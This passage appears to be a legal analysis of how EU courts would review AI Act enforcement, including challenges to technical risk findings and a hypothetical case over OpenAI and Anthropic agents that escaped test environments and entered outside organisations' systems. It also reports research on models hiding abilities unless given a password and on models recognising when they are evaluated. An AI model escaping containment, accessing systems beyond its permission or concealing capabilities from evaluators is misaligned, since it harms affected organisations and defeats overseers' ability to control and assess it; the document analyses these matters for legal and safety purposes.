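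The provider would have a better chance if it asked for less than a full suspension. A judge can suspend only part of an obligation, as in the first Amazon order, which suspended publication but not compilation. A provider could ask to keep selling its model only to existing customers and with a temporary filter.

If the Commission demanded a provider's model weights, a leak could not be undone. But ByteDance's case suggests that a judge will not assume that the Commission leaks secrets. The provider would need evidence of a specific weakness in how the Commission planned to store or use the weights.

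The court also takes time to decide on the application. ByteDance waited 81 days and Amazon 83. If the provider that had to install a filter by 30 April applied on 1 April, a similar wait would last until about 21 June. The provider should therefore also ask for a provisional suspension, which the court can grant before the Commission has responded. Amazon obtained one after 22 days.

### What is a late win worth?

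An AI Act case would probably count as one of the General Court's "other direct actions", which took an average of 23.4 months to reach judgment in 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the EU. Competition judgments took 32.5 months, down from 42.6 in 2024. An appeal would add 16.7 months if it took the average time for all Court of Justice cases reported in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). The whole dispute could easily last more than three years.

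A provider can ask the General Court for an expedited procedure. The court granted 11 such requests between 2021 and 2025, including one from ByteDance, and refused 85. ByteDance lost its case in July 2024, eight months after it sued, as Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules that TikTok is ‘gatekeeper’ for purposes of DMA* reports.

Apple and Meta had also sued over their designations by November 2023, according to Wolters Kluwer's *TikTok Raises the Ante Before the General Court*. Apple lost nearly 32 months later. Meta partly won a case under the same law in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). Amazon lost its main case in November 2025, after more than 28 months.

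Frontier models are superseded faster than that. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, had overtaken it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by June, and retired it in January 2026, 22 months after its release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, later introduced GPT-4o, and removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT just over two years after its release. If the Commission had withdrawn either model at launch, an average General Court case would have ended at about the time the company was retiring the model anyway.

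A late win would still help the provider with its next model, because the Commission would find it harder to make the same demand again. The Commission also could not fine the provider for ignoring a request that the court had annulled. However, the provider must still have an interest in the case when the court rules. If it has already retired the model, it should explain that it plans to claim damages or that the Commission could repeat the mistake.

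Damages are a weak substitute for selling the model. Under Article 340 TFEU, as the courts interpret it, the provider would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, an actual loss, and a direct link between the two. An annulment does not automatically prove any of these, and UPS won an annulment but lost its damages claim. Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, claimed about €1.7 billion after the courts annulled the Commission's veto of its merger with Legrand, but received only €50,000.

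An AI provider would have to estimate what it would have sold without the withdrawal. If it had launched a successor three months later, the Commission would argue that the loss stopped then. The Commission could also argue that it would otherwise have lawfully restricted the model, so the provider would have lost some of those sales anyway.

The provider could not use these difficulties to obtain interim relief. In *Amazon*, the Vice-President held that uncertainty about a later damages claim does not in itself make a financial loss irreparable. A judge may therefore refuse to suspend a withdrawal on the ground that the provider can claim damages later, and the provider may then win the case but still fail to get damages.

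## How closely will judges examine a technical finding about AI risk?

EU judges will check whether the AI Office's test results support the Commission's conclusion, but they will not rerun the tests. How much a provider gains from that check depends on what it is challenging. The judges can change a fine to any amount they consider right, up to the legal maximum, but they can only uphold or annul a request to withdraw a model.

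### Changing a fine and annulling a request

Article 101(5) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over decisions "fixing a fine". In December 2025 the General Court used the same power under competition law. The Commission had fined Intel for paying computer makers to delay, cancel or limit products that used a rival's chips. The court upheld the decision but reduced the fine, according to the CJEU press release *Intel Corporation v Commission* (2025). Agence Europe's *General Court of EU reduces fine imposed on Intel in September 2023* reports a cut from €376.4 million to €237.1 million.

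According to LexBlog, the court cut Intel's fine because the company's conduct affected only a small part of its sales of the chips concerned. The court did not have to follow the Commission's fining guidelines and did not recalculate the fine factor by factor. By analogy, an AI developer could admit that it had failed to assess a risk and still ask for a lower fine because the failure concerned one rarely used function.

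Judges fairly often reduce fines in competition cases. Paul, Weiss' *EU Court Reduces Intel's Fine for Naked Restrictions in CPU Market* cites research from 2017 in which almost 25% of appeals to the General Court led to a reduction, and describes full annulment as unusual. The size of the reduction varies a lot. Credit Suisse's fine fell from €83.2 million to €29 million, while Google's fine over Android fell by only €200 million from €4.3 billion. Judges can also increase a fine, as they did in 2007 when they added €54,000 to BASF's fine for a cartel in an animal-feed additive.

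Article 101(5) does not cover Article 93 requests, so judges cannot replace a request to withdraw a model with a request to add a filter, or declare the model safe. If they annul the request, the law treats it as if it had never existed, and the provider can put the model back on sale without seeking permission. Article 266 TFEU requires the Commission to comply with the judgment, but the Commission can still make a new request that avoids the mistake. If the court objected only to the reasons the Commission gave, the new request might arrive within weeks.

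New evidence helps a provider more against a fine than against a withdrawal request. Judges normally assess whether a decision was lawful on the facts at the time the Commission took it. Tests that a provider runs a year later cannot undermine a withdrawal request unless they expose a flaw the request already had when the Commission made it. When judges set the amount of a fine, they can consider later information.

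A provider with new, reassuring results may therefore do better to take them to the Commission and ask it to lift the request. If the Commission refused to consider substantial new facts, the provider could probably challenge that refusal in court.

A fine for ignoring an Article 93 request involves both kinds of review. Even if the provider missed the deadline for challenging the request, judges could reduce the fine, perhaps to a token sum, if the risk turned out to be slight.

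### What judges check in a technical finding

EU judges decide questions of law for themselves and review the facts fully, but they leave the Commission a margin of judgement on complex economic and technical questions, where they look for a "manifest error". *Judicial Review in European Competition Law* defends this limit on the ground that judges who went further would be enforcing competition law themselves. The courts have reviewed the Commission's findings more strictly than the phrase "manifest error" suggests, and have not required a mistake to be blatant.

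The usual statement of what judges check comes from *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a case about a merger between Tetra Laval, which makes drinks cartons, and Sidel, a French maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the merger in 2001 because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its dominance in cartons to win customers for Sidel's machines. The Court of First Instance annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment.

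The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion. But according to a summary of the test on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal briefings, judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether the Commission considered all the necessary information. They must also check whether the evidence can support the conclusion.

The Court of Justice agreed that the Commission's evidence was "insufficient, incomplete, insignificant, inconsistent", in a passage that Agence Europe quotes. According to Arnold & Porter's *Tetra Laval/Sidel* (2005), the Commission had also not taken proper account of Tetra Laval's promises about its future behaviour. An AI provider that offered a filter could cite this part of the case if the Commission requested a withdrawal without considering the offer.

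The Court was demanding because the Commission was predicting events several steps ahead, where cause and effect are "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish". A finding about AI risk often depends on a similar chain of events. A model's correct answers about growing a virus lead to an attack only if someone intends one, obtains the materials and succeeds in the laboratory. The provider can ask judges to check the evidence for each step, but Article 93(1)(b) requires only a serious and substantiated concern, so the Commission does not have to show that an attack is likely.

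Tetra Laval also won soon enough to benefit from the judgment. It used the expedited procedure and got the judgment within a year of the prohibition. The Commission approved the merger with conditions in January 2003, while its appeal against the judgment was still pending.

Judges also check how carefully the Commission worked. The leading authority is still *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), a case about a Japanese microscope. The Court of Justice held that where the Commission has a margin of judgement on technical matters, procedural guarantees become even more important, including the duty to examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially.

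The Commission admitted that it always followed its expert group because it had no other source of information. But nothing showed that the group knew enough about chemistry, biology and the other fields in which the university would use the microscope, or had asked anyone who did. The Commission had also copied its reasons from a 1981 decision of its own. The Court declared the decision invalid without ruling on whether the European microscope was as good as the Japanese one. An AI provider could likewise win without persuading judges that its model is safe.

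Ibáñez Colomo's *Law, Policy, Expertise* says that judges in competition cases expect the Commission to use the best available evidence, which includes relying on expert consensus. This standard works better in economics than in AI evaluation, where experts often have no consensus on how to test for a dangerous capability. A provider could still object if the Commission used a method that most evaluators had abandoned.

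Judges are supposed to examine fines even more closely. In *Chalkor* (2011), a case about a copper tube cartel, the Court of Justice held that judges may not use the Commission's margin of judgement as a reason to skip an in-depth review of the law and the facts. The company must still raise its own objections, because judges will not normally search the file for mistakes on its behalf.

### Cases the Commission lost and won

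Intel's earlier dispute shows that judges can annul a decision over its technical analysis. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly over loyalty rebates to computer makers. Its decision included an "as-efficient competitor" test, which estimated whether a rival with Intel's costs could have matched the rebates without making a loss.

In 2014 the General Court held that the Commission had not needed to run the as-efficient-competitor test properly, or at all, and so saw no need to address all of Intel's criticisms of it, according to Mondaq's *Happy 24th birthday CJEU's Intel judgment bursts Commission's balloon*. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2017. It held that because the test had played an important part in the Commission's assessment, the General Court had to consider all of Intel's arguments against the test.

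When the General Court re-examined the case in 2022, it found the Commission's analysis incomplete, partly because the Commission had not properly considered how much of the market the rebates covered or how long they lasted. The court annulled that part of the decision and the whole fine, because it could not tell how much of the fine related to the rest of Intel's conduct. The CJEU reports that the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal more than 15 years after the original decision. The smaller fine that the General Court cut in 2025 was for the remaining conduct.

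*Intel* suggests that if the Commission fined an AI provider and relied heavily on an evaluation of the model, judges would have to address the provider's criticisms of that evaluation, even though the Commission does not need an evaluation to impose a fine.

The Commission won against Microsoft partly because the court allowed it a wide margin of judgement on technical questions. In 2004 the Commission had fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to disclose technical information that rivals needed to make their server software work with Windows. Microsoft disputed how closely the products had to work together. In *Microsoft* (2007), the Court of First Instance held that complex technical assessments receive only limited review, found no manifest error on this point, and upheld the fine and the disclosure order. An AI company that offers only a reasonable alternative reading of the test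 results could lose for the same reason.

The court did annul the Commission's requirement that Microsoft pay for an outside monitoring trustee with access to its staff, documents and source code, because the Commission had no legal power to impose it. A provider could not make the same general objection to outside evaluators now, since the AI Act expressly allows the Commission to appoint them.

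The closest precedent for a disputed safety test concerns titanium dioxide, a white pigment. In 2019 the Commission classified some powders containing it as suspected carcinogens, relying on an expert committee's reading of a study on rats. In *CWS Powder Coatings* (2022), the General Court annulled the classification because the committee had used the wrong density when calculating how far the particles had overloaded the rats' lungs. It had used the density of single particles, although the particles clump together and then take up more room.

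The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025, though it thought the General Court had gone too far in assessing the science in places. The case is encouraging for a provider that can identify a specific flaw on which the Commission's conclusion depends, but it would be much less useful to one that simply preferred a different test.

### What the Amazon and Zalando judgments add

The General Court considered a different kind of question in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), where Amazon unsuccessfully challenged the rule in the Digital Services Act that places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The court accepted that these duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but it applied the same lenient test as in *Fedesa* and did not find the rule "manifestly inappropriate". The possibility of a less restrictive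 rule was not enough to make this one unlawful.

Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, argues that the Amazon judgment supports preventive, intrusive supervision of systemic risk, with broad discretion for institutions and limited judicial review. That seems right for a challenge to the law itself, so a provider that attacked Article 55 as disproportionate could expect a similar answer. It is less clear that the AI Office would have the same discretion when it makes a finding about one model, because Amazon had not disputed that its platform met the legal threshold and the judges did not have to review a contested technical finding.

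Amazon complained that the Commission's impact assessment underestimated the cost of the new rules. The court replied that legislators do not always need an impact assessment, and that mistakes in one would not be enough to make the law disproportionate. The Commission cannot use this defence for a request under Article 93(1)(b), because the AI Act makes an evaluation a condition of the request.

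Two other parts of the judgment are less favourable to AI companies. Amazon argued that online marketplaces could not create systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not form an interconnected system. The court rejected this because the Digital Services Act covers risks to society that could affect a large part of the population. The AI Act has its own definition of systemic risk, but judges would probably also reject a developer's argument that its model was not part of a "system". The court also dismissed Amazon's claim that dangerous products would not spread faster on a large platform, because Amazon offered no evidence for it.

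Zalando, a fashion retailer, lost its challenge to its status as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act, partly because it lacked data about its own customers. It sold its own products alongside those of other sellers, and only users exposed to the other sellers' information counted towards the threshold for that status. Zalando estimated from the value of the other sellers' sales that about 30 million people qualified. But it could not separate them from the rest, so the Commission could count all 83 million users, according to the CJEU's *Zalando v Commission* (2025). The court also rejected Zalando's complaint that the law was too uncertain. Zalando said it would appeal, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025).

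By analogy with Zalando, a developer that keeps no record of how many people use a dangerous function may have to accept a cautious estimate from the Commission. The analogy should not go much further, because a missing safety test does not show that the model has the untested capability. Zalando's users certainly existed, and the only question was which of them to count.

### Who carries out the evaluation?

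The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Judges would not annul a decision just because few people had worked on it. But a small unit is more likely to adopt outside experts' conclusions without checking them, or to leave a provider's technical objections unanswered, and a lack of staff would not excuse either mistake.

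Under its Procedural Regulation, the European Commission can find outside experts through an open call, a standing list drawn up from such a call, or a public procurement procedure, or it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such links do not automatically disqualify anyone, so a testing company that worked for a rival provider eight months ago might still be appointed.

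A provider's objections to an expert must concern the criteria in Article 92(2) of the AI Act, which are expertise in AI, independence from providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The standard of proof is very high. The provider's observations must "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet these criteria, and even then the regulation allows the Commission to end the appointment but does not require it to.

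The criteria do not mention biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. An excellent machine-learning researcher could therefore qualify to evaluate whether a model helps people design pathogens. The provider would struggle to use its formal right of objection against that researcher, but it could rely on the microscope case in court. The Commission can easily avoid the problem by having a virologist advise the evaluators, since the Court of Justice accepted that experts may take advice on subjects outside their expertise.

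Judges also require less evidence to find a lack of impartiality than the Procedural Regulation does. In *August Wolff* (2019), the Commission had restricted a hormone cream on the advice of a medicines committee. The committee's lead expert worked for the German medicines agency, which was in a court dispute with the manufacturer over the same cream. The Court of Justice annulled the decision as far as it affected the manufacturer, because the arrangement raised a legitimate doubt about impartiality that the authorities could not dispel. The manufacturer did not have to prove that the expert was biased.

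A provider might cite this judgment if members of the Scientific Panel issued an alert about a model and the Commission then appointed the same people to evaluate it. Raising a concern is less serious than being in a lawsuit with the company, so the argument might fail. The Commission would still be wise to choose other panel members.

### Where test results are open to attack

Two trials published in February 2026 show how much a finding can depend on what the testers measure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without it.

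In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices perform laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from genetic material. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The laboratory trial gives a provider a serious argument against a decision that treats good written answers as proof of practical help with weapons. The trial does not prove that language models are harmless, because very few people in either group succeeded, the group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and newer models may help more. To meet the *Tetra Laval* standard, the Commission should explain why the written test is informative about the real danger, or add a test that measures that danger more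 directly.

Scoring is another weak point. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and found that flaws in these tests can overstate or understate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. One test counted empty responses as successes. This kind of error is easy to explain to a judge, who does not need to understand how the model works to see that an empty response should not count as a successful cyberattack.

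Other research helps the Commission more, because it shows that a provider's tests may miss abilities its model has. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. On a programming task, further training was the only method they tried that revealed the ability in one kind of model. A provider that has only asked its model questions therefore cannot be sure what the model could do after retraining. This matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

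A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, though less reliably than people could. This casts some doubt on both sides' results, but it is a bigger problem for the side relying on the model's good behaviour.

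### Example: two tests that disagree

Suppose that in 2027 the Commission has outside experts test whether a model can break into simulated company networks. The model breaks into 31 of 40. The provider had already tested it on the same 40 networks and recorded one break-in. The Commission requests that the provider withdraw the model, and the provider goes to court.

Both results could be correct. Suppose the model has a 3% chance of success each time it attacks a network, and the provider allowed one attempt per network while the experts allowed 50. The provider should then expect about one break-in. The chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, so the experts should expect about 31 break-ins.

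The judges would therefore have to consider which test is more relevant to the danger. For cyberattacks, the Commission has a good case for allowing many attempts, because software can easily repeat an attack and the attacker can see when it has worked. The provider could reply that many real networks block an intruder after a few failures. Allowing many attempts would be much less convincing for biological weapons, since a novice who received 50 different instructions might not know which one was right.

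The experts had also switched off the provider's safety filter, while the provider had left it on. Here is how the provider's main objections might fare:

| Objection | Likely strength |
|---|---|
| The experts allowed too many attempts | Weak, unless real networks would have stopped them |
| The experts switched off the filter | Strong if customers cannot remove or get around it |
| The experts tested an older version | Strong if the current version is clearly less capable |
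| The experts knew AI but not network security | Strong if nobody with that knowledge advised them |
| The provider's own test found little danger | Weak alone, stronger if the Commission ignored it |

The filter is probably the provider's best argument against a withdrawal. The experts showed that the underlying model is dangerous, but the Commission wants to remove a product that includes a filter. If the Commission never tested that product, its evidence may be accurate and still not support its conclusion. It could supply the missing support by showing that the experts could get around the filter, or that thieves could easily steal the weights and run the model without the filter.

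The Commission must also explain why it gave more weight to the experts' test than to the provider's. A short explanation would be enough if it covered the number of attempts and the filter. If the decision did not mention the provider's results, the provider could argue that the Commission had not examined the case carefully, and would have a good chance of getting the decision annulled even if the experts' test was the better one.

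The Commission could more easily defend a milder request, such as one only for a limit on repeated attacks. The 31 break-ins would probably be enough to substantiate its concern, because the limit would address what made the experts' result so much worse than the provider's.

The Commission might instead fine the provider for failing to assess the risk properly. It would have to prove that a single attempt per network was an inadequate test and that the provider was at least negligent in relying on it. If most leading developers allowed dozens of attempts in 2027, the Commission would have a strong case. If practice varied, the judges might cancel the fine, or uphold the finding of infringement but reduce the fine because the provider had made a real effort to test.

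If the judges annulled the withdrawal because of the filter, the provider could put the model back on sale the same day. The Commission could then repeat the test with the filter on, which might take only a few weeks, and request withdrawal again if the model still broke into the networks. The provider would do better to ask for that test during the original evaluation. If the Commission refused without a good reason, the provider could use the refusal in court as evidence that the Commission had not examined the case carefully.

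## Would cases over AI agents that escaped testing survive a challenge?

A fine for the escapes would probably not survive a challenge, because the escapes happened during testing and before the Commission's power to fine began. The Commission would have a better case if it showed that OpenAI or Anthropic kept selling a model in the EU after that power began without properly reassessing the model's risks. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was not publicly known to have opened proceedings against either company, so this analysis is hypothetical.

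### What happened and what the Commission asked

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had entered three other organisations' systems during testing (Fortune, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar Google incident, disclosed in September, and one in May in which OpenAI models left testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that the AI Act required on the May incident.

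Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the Commission's inquiry into the summer incidents public on 14 October. The AI Office had found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent the companies information requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk reports that in November the Office asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

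Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, while the Commission said it was still assessing the replies.

### What does the Act exempt?

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case rely mainly on Article 2(8). In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the article excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

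The definition of a general-purpose AI model may help the companies even more. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. If an unreleased model falls outside the definition, neither the duties in Article 55 nor the Commission's powers under Articles 92 and 93 cover it, however dangerous it is.

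Article 2(6) is much less useful to them. It exempts models that a developer built and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and a company that plans to sell a model has another purpose. Pistillo compares this exemption with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it is small-scale and takes place under controlled conditions. By that standard, a small model built to study deception might qualify, but a commercial model that escaped its test environment would fail both the purpose and control requirements. Pistillo accepts that the comparison is uncertain, partly because some scientific projects are enormous.

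The last sentence of Article 2(8), which keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, looks like a weak basis for a case over an escaped agent. The Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the model enters a real company's systems, and that a developer should not keep an exemption for laboratory work after losing control of the test. But Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on whether the system complies with the Act, and that describes a deliberate trial.

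### Do the duties start before release?

The Commission argues more broadly that a company can breach its duty to assess risks while a model is still in development. It told Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

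The Act supports the view that providers have duties during development. Article 55(1)(b) names development as a source of the risks that a provider must assess. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission treats this notification, documenting tests and mitigating the sources of systemic risk as duties that apply during development. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

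The companies would reply that under Recital 97 the obligations apply once a model is on the market, and that a voluntary code cannot extend the law. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models, reads Article 2(8) as exempting everything from planning to the training that follows pre-training.

A court could reconcile the two positions by holding that a company that releases a model must show it had assessed the risks from developing the model as well as from using it. If the company never released the model, Article 55 would not apply. This reading is probably the most likely because it gives effect to the word "development" without making Article 2(8) pointless. Under this reading, an escape in July could be evidence that the risk assessment for a model released in September was poor, but the escape would not be an infringement when it happened.

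### Can a model reach the EU market by escaping?

A Commission official made a narrower argument to Euronews anonymously. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. The company operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

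This does not fit the text well, though it sounds sensible. Under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when its model entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to describe an escaped agent as put into service.

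The Commission could cite the 2017 *Intel* judgment, in which the Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can cover conduct abroad with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. But the law in that case plainly prohibited such conduct within the EU, and the dispute was about whether it also applied abroad. Here, Article 2(8) would exclude a pre-release test even if it took place in Brussels.

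According to Euronews, the Commission compares the incidents to a virus escaping a laboratory. The comparison supports regulating tests, but it is a poor argument that the AI Act already does so. A separate EU directive on genetically modified micro-organisms sets containment rules for laboratories and requires them to report accidents, while the AI Act has no equivalent chapter.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled whether, or how, the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. He pointed to the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether that argument should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape. Regulators could reasonably ask about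 prevention if Article 55 already covers the model, but the answer cannot bring an exempt model within the Act.

If the companies are right about testing, victims would have to rely on other laws, such as those on hacking and data protection. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gap left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI liability directive. A court might sympathise with a victim but would hesitate to fill that gap by stretching a law that carries large fines.

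For an unreleased model, the official's argument works only if the escape had an effect in the EU. If all three organisations in Anthropic's case were American and no EU customers suffered, the Commission would have to rely on its broader argument.

For a model already on sale in the EU, the victims' location matters much less, because Article 55 requires the company to assess risks and the company can breach that duty before anyone is harmed. But location could still affect the size of a fine and whether the company had to report the incident. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A hack that exposed Europeans' personal data might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights rules. A brief intrusion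 into an American company with no EU customers would be harder to fit into any of these categories.

### Models that staff already use

The Commission may have a better argument if employees used the model before it escaped. Employees commonly use models before release. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and Anthropic made substantial internal use of versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before deploying it, according to Pistillo.

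Pistillo's best argument for covering such models combines two provisions. Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service by supplying it for "own use in the Union". Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An agent will usually be such a system because, as the European Commission explains, it typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface. So if engineers in a Dublin office used an unreleased agent for ordinary work in June, the Commission could argue that the agent's model was already on the market when the agent escaped in July.

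The companies could reply that use in San Francisco is not use in the Union, and that a recital cannot widen the definition of placing on the market in the Act's articles. They could also point to Recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, under the recital's next sentence (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. It is unclear whether this overrides the exemption.

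Pistillo considers the whole question open. The answer could depend on a company's access records, so the AI Office should ask who used the model, where and for what.

### The escapes came before the fining power

The Commission also has a timing problem. The duties in Article 55 began on 2 August 2025, but the fines in Article 101 took effect only on 2 August 2026, after both companies had disclosed their incidents. Article 49 of the Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one the law provided at the time of the conduct, and in July the Act provided no fine for model providers.

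The Commission could cite *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta* (2011), where the Court of Justice let it fine a steel company for a cartel that had breached a treaty no longer in force. But that treaty had also provided for fines, so the company had always been liable to one, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic.

To avoid this problem, the Commission would have to show an infringement that continued after 2 August. It could argue that a company kept a model on sale in the EU without reassessing it after the escape. A failure to report might also count as continuing until the company files the report, so the May incident could matter. But OpenAI could argue that the May tests were exempt, or that what happened was not a serious incident.

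An Article 93 request does not have this weakness, because it deals with a present risk and does not punish past conduct.

### Taking a case through the steps

The limited right to refuse self-incriminating answers matters first, because the companies are still answering questions. The Commission can ask a company how many incidents happened and what it changed afterwards, but cannot make it admit that its earlier risk assessment was inadequate. The companies also have other reasons to answer carefully, since the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating both of them and a nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the lawsuit is completely without merit.

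A company that received its request on 14 October would have until 24 December to challenge it in court. The company would probably lose if it argued only that testing is exempt, because the Commission needs some answers, such as whether the model was already on sale, to find out whether the exemption applies.

The companies could not challenge the opening of fining proceedings, but they could make their full argument about testing in their reply to the preliminary findings. If the dispute reached court, the judges would decide for themselves what Article 2(8) means, because that is a question of law.

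The Commission would also have to prove that the company breached a duty. An escape alone would not be enough, because Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate risks, not to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. A company that had tested its barriers carefully and reacted quickly might have complied. The duty to provide cybersecurity would be an awkward alternative basis for a case, since it is mainly about protecting the model from attackers rather than preventing the model from harming others.

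To contest a finding of negligence, a company might argue that nobody had expected such an escape. The Next Web described the Hugging Face breach as the first documented case of its kind. The argument would be harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic because OpenAI had its own incident in May, and neither company could use it for conduct after August.

If the Commission preferred an Article 93 measure, it would need one that addressed the danger. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the company fixed its safety problems. Pandit also warned that a provider facing a market restriction could say it had already shut down the model and was using another.

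Withdrawing a model from the EU market would have a similar weakness, because its developer could still test the next one in California. The developer could argue that the measure was unsuitable for its aim and therefore disproportionate.

The companies' prospects would therefore vary a lot with what the Commission did:

| Possible Commission step | Company's best objection | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
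| More questions about the escapes | Testing is exempt | Weak |
| Fine for the escape itself | It came before release and before the fining power | Strong |
| Fine for not reporting it | It was not a "serious incident" | Depends on the harm |
| Fine for not reassessing a model on sale | The existing assessment was adequate | Depends on the records |
| Request for a safeguard on a model on sale | The evidence concerns a different model | Weak if the AI Office evaluated the right one |
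| Withdrawal of a model on sale | It would not make testing safer | Strong unless that model is also dangerous |

OpenAI and Anthropic would gain little by complaining that the reported inquiries do not include Google. In *Ahlström* (1993), a case about wood pulp producers, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot escape a penalty just because another company was not fined.

A court might also accept the Commission's view of the Act but still cancel the Commission's first fine. The companies could argue that they could not have foreseen the theory about escaped models, since the official described it only after the incidents. They would find it harder to say this about the broader lifecycle argument, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines had already set it out.

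### The best case for each side

The companies would have their strongest case if the model came from a completely new training run, only staff in California had used it, and the systems it entered belonged to an American company with no EU customers. The developer would also have told the AI Office, rebuilt its test environment before 2 August and never released the model. The Commission could then point to no model on the EU market, no effect in the EU and no conduct from the period when it could impose fines. It could still ask whether the developer's other models posed the same danger.

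The Commission would have its best case if a developer had sold a model in the EU since March 2026 and then, in July, tested a new version that escaped and entered a German company's systems. The guidelines treat versions from the same large pre-training run as one model, so the Commission could argue that the test came after the model's release and that Article 2(8) did not apply.

Suppose the developer then kept selling the existing version through the autumn without checking whether it could do the same, despite having promised under the Code to reassess risks after a serious incident. Because the guidelines are not binding, the developer could argue that the new version was a separate model, but the Commission could still fine it for failing to reassess the version on sale. If an evaluation showed that this version was dangerous too, the Commission could also request a safeguard without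 proving a breach.

Euronews reports that the real incidents happened before the models were released, which favours the companies. But if either company has since released the model that escaped, the Commission could ask what the company learned from the escape and what it changed before the release.
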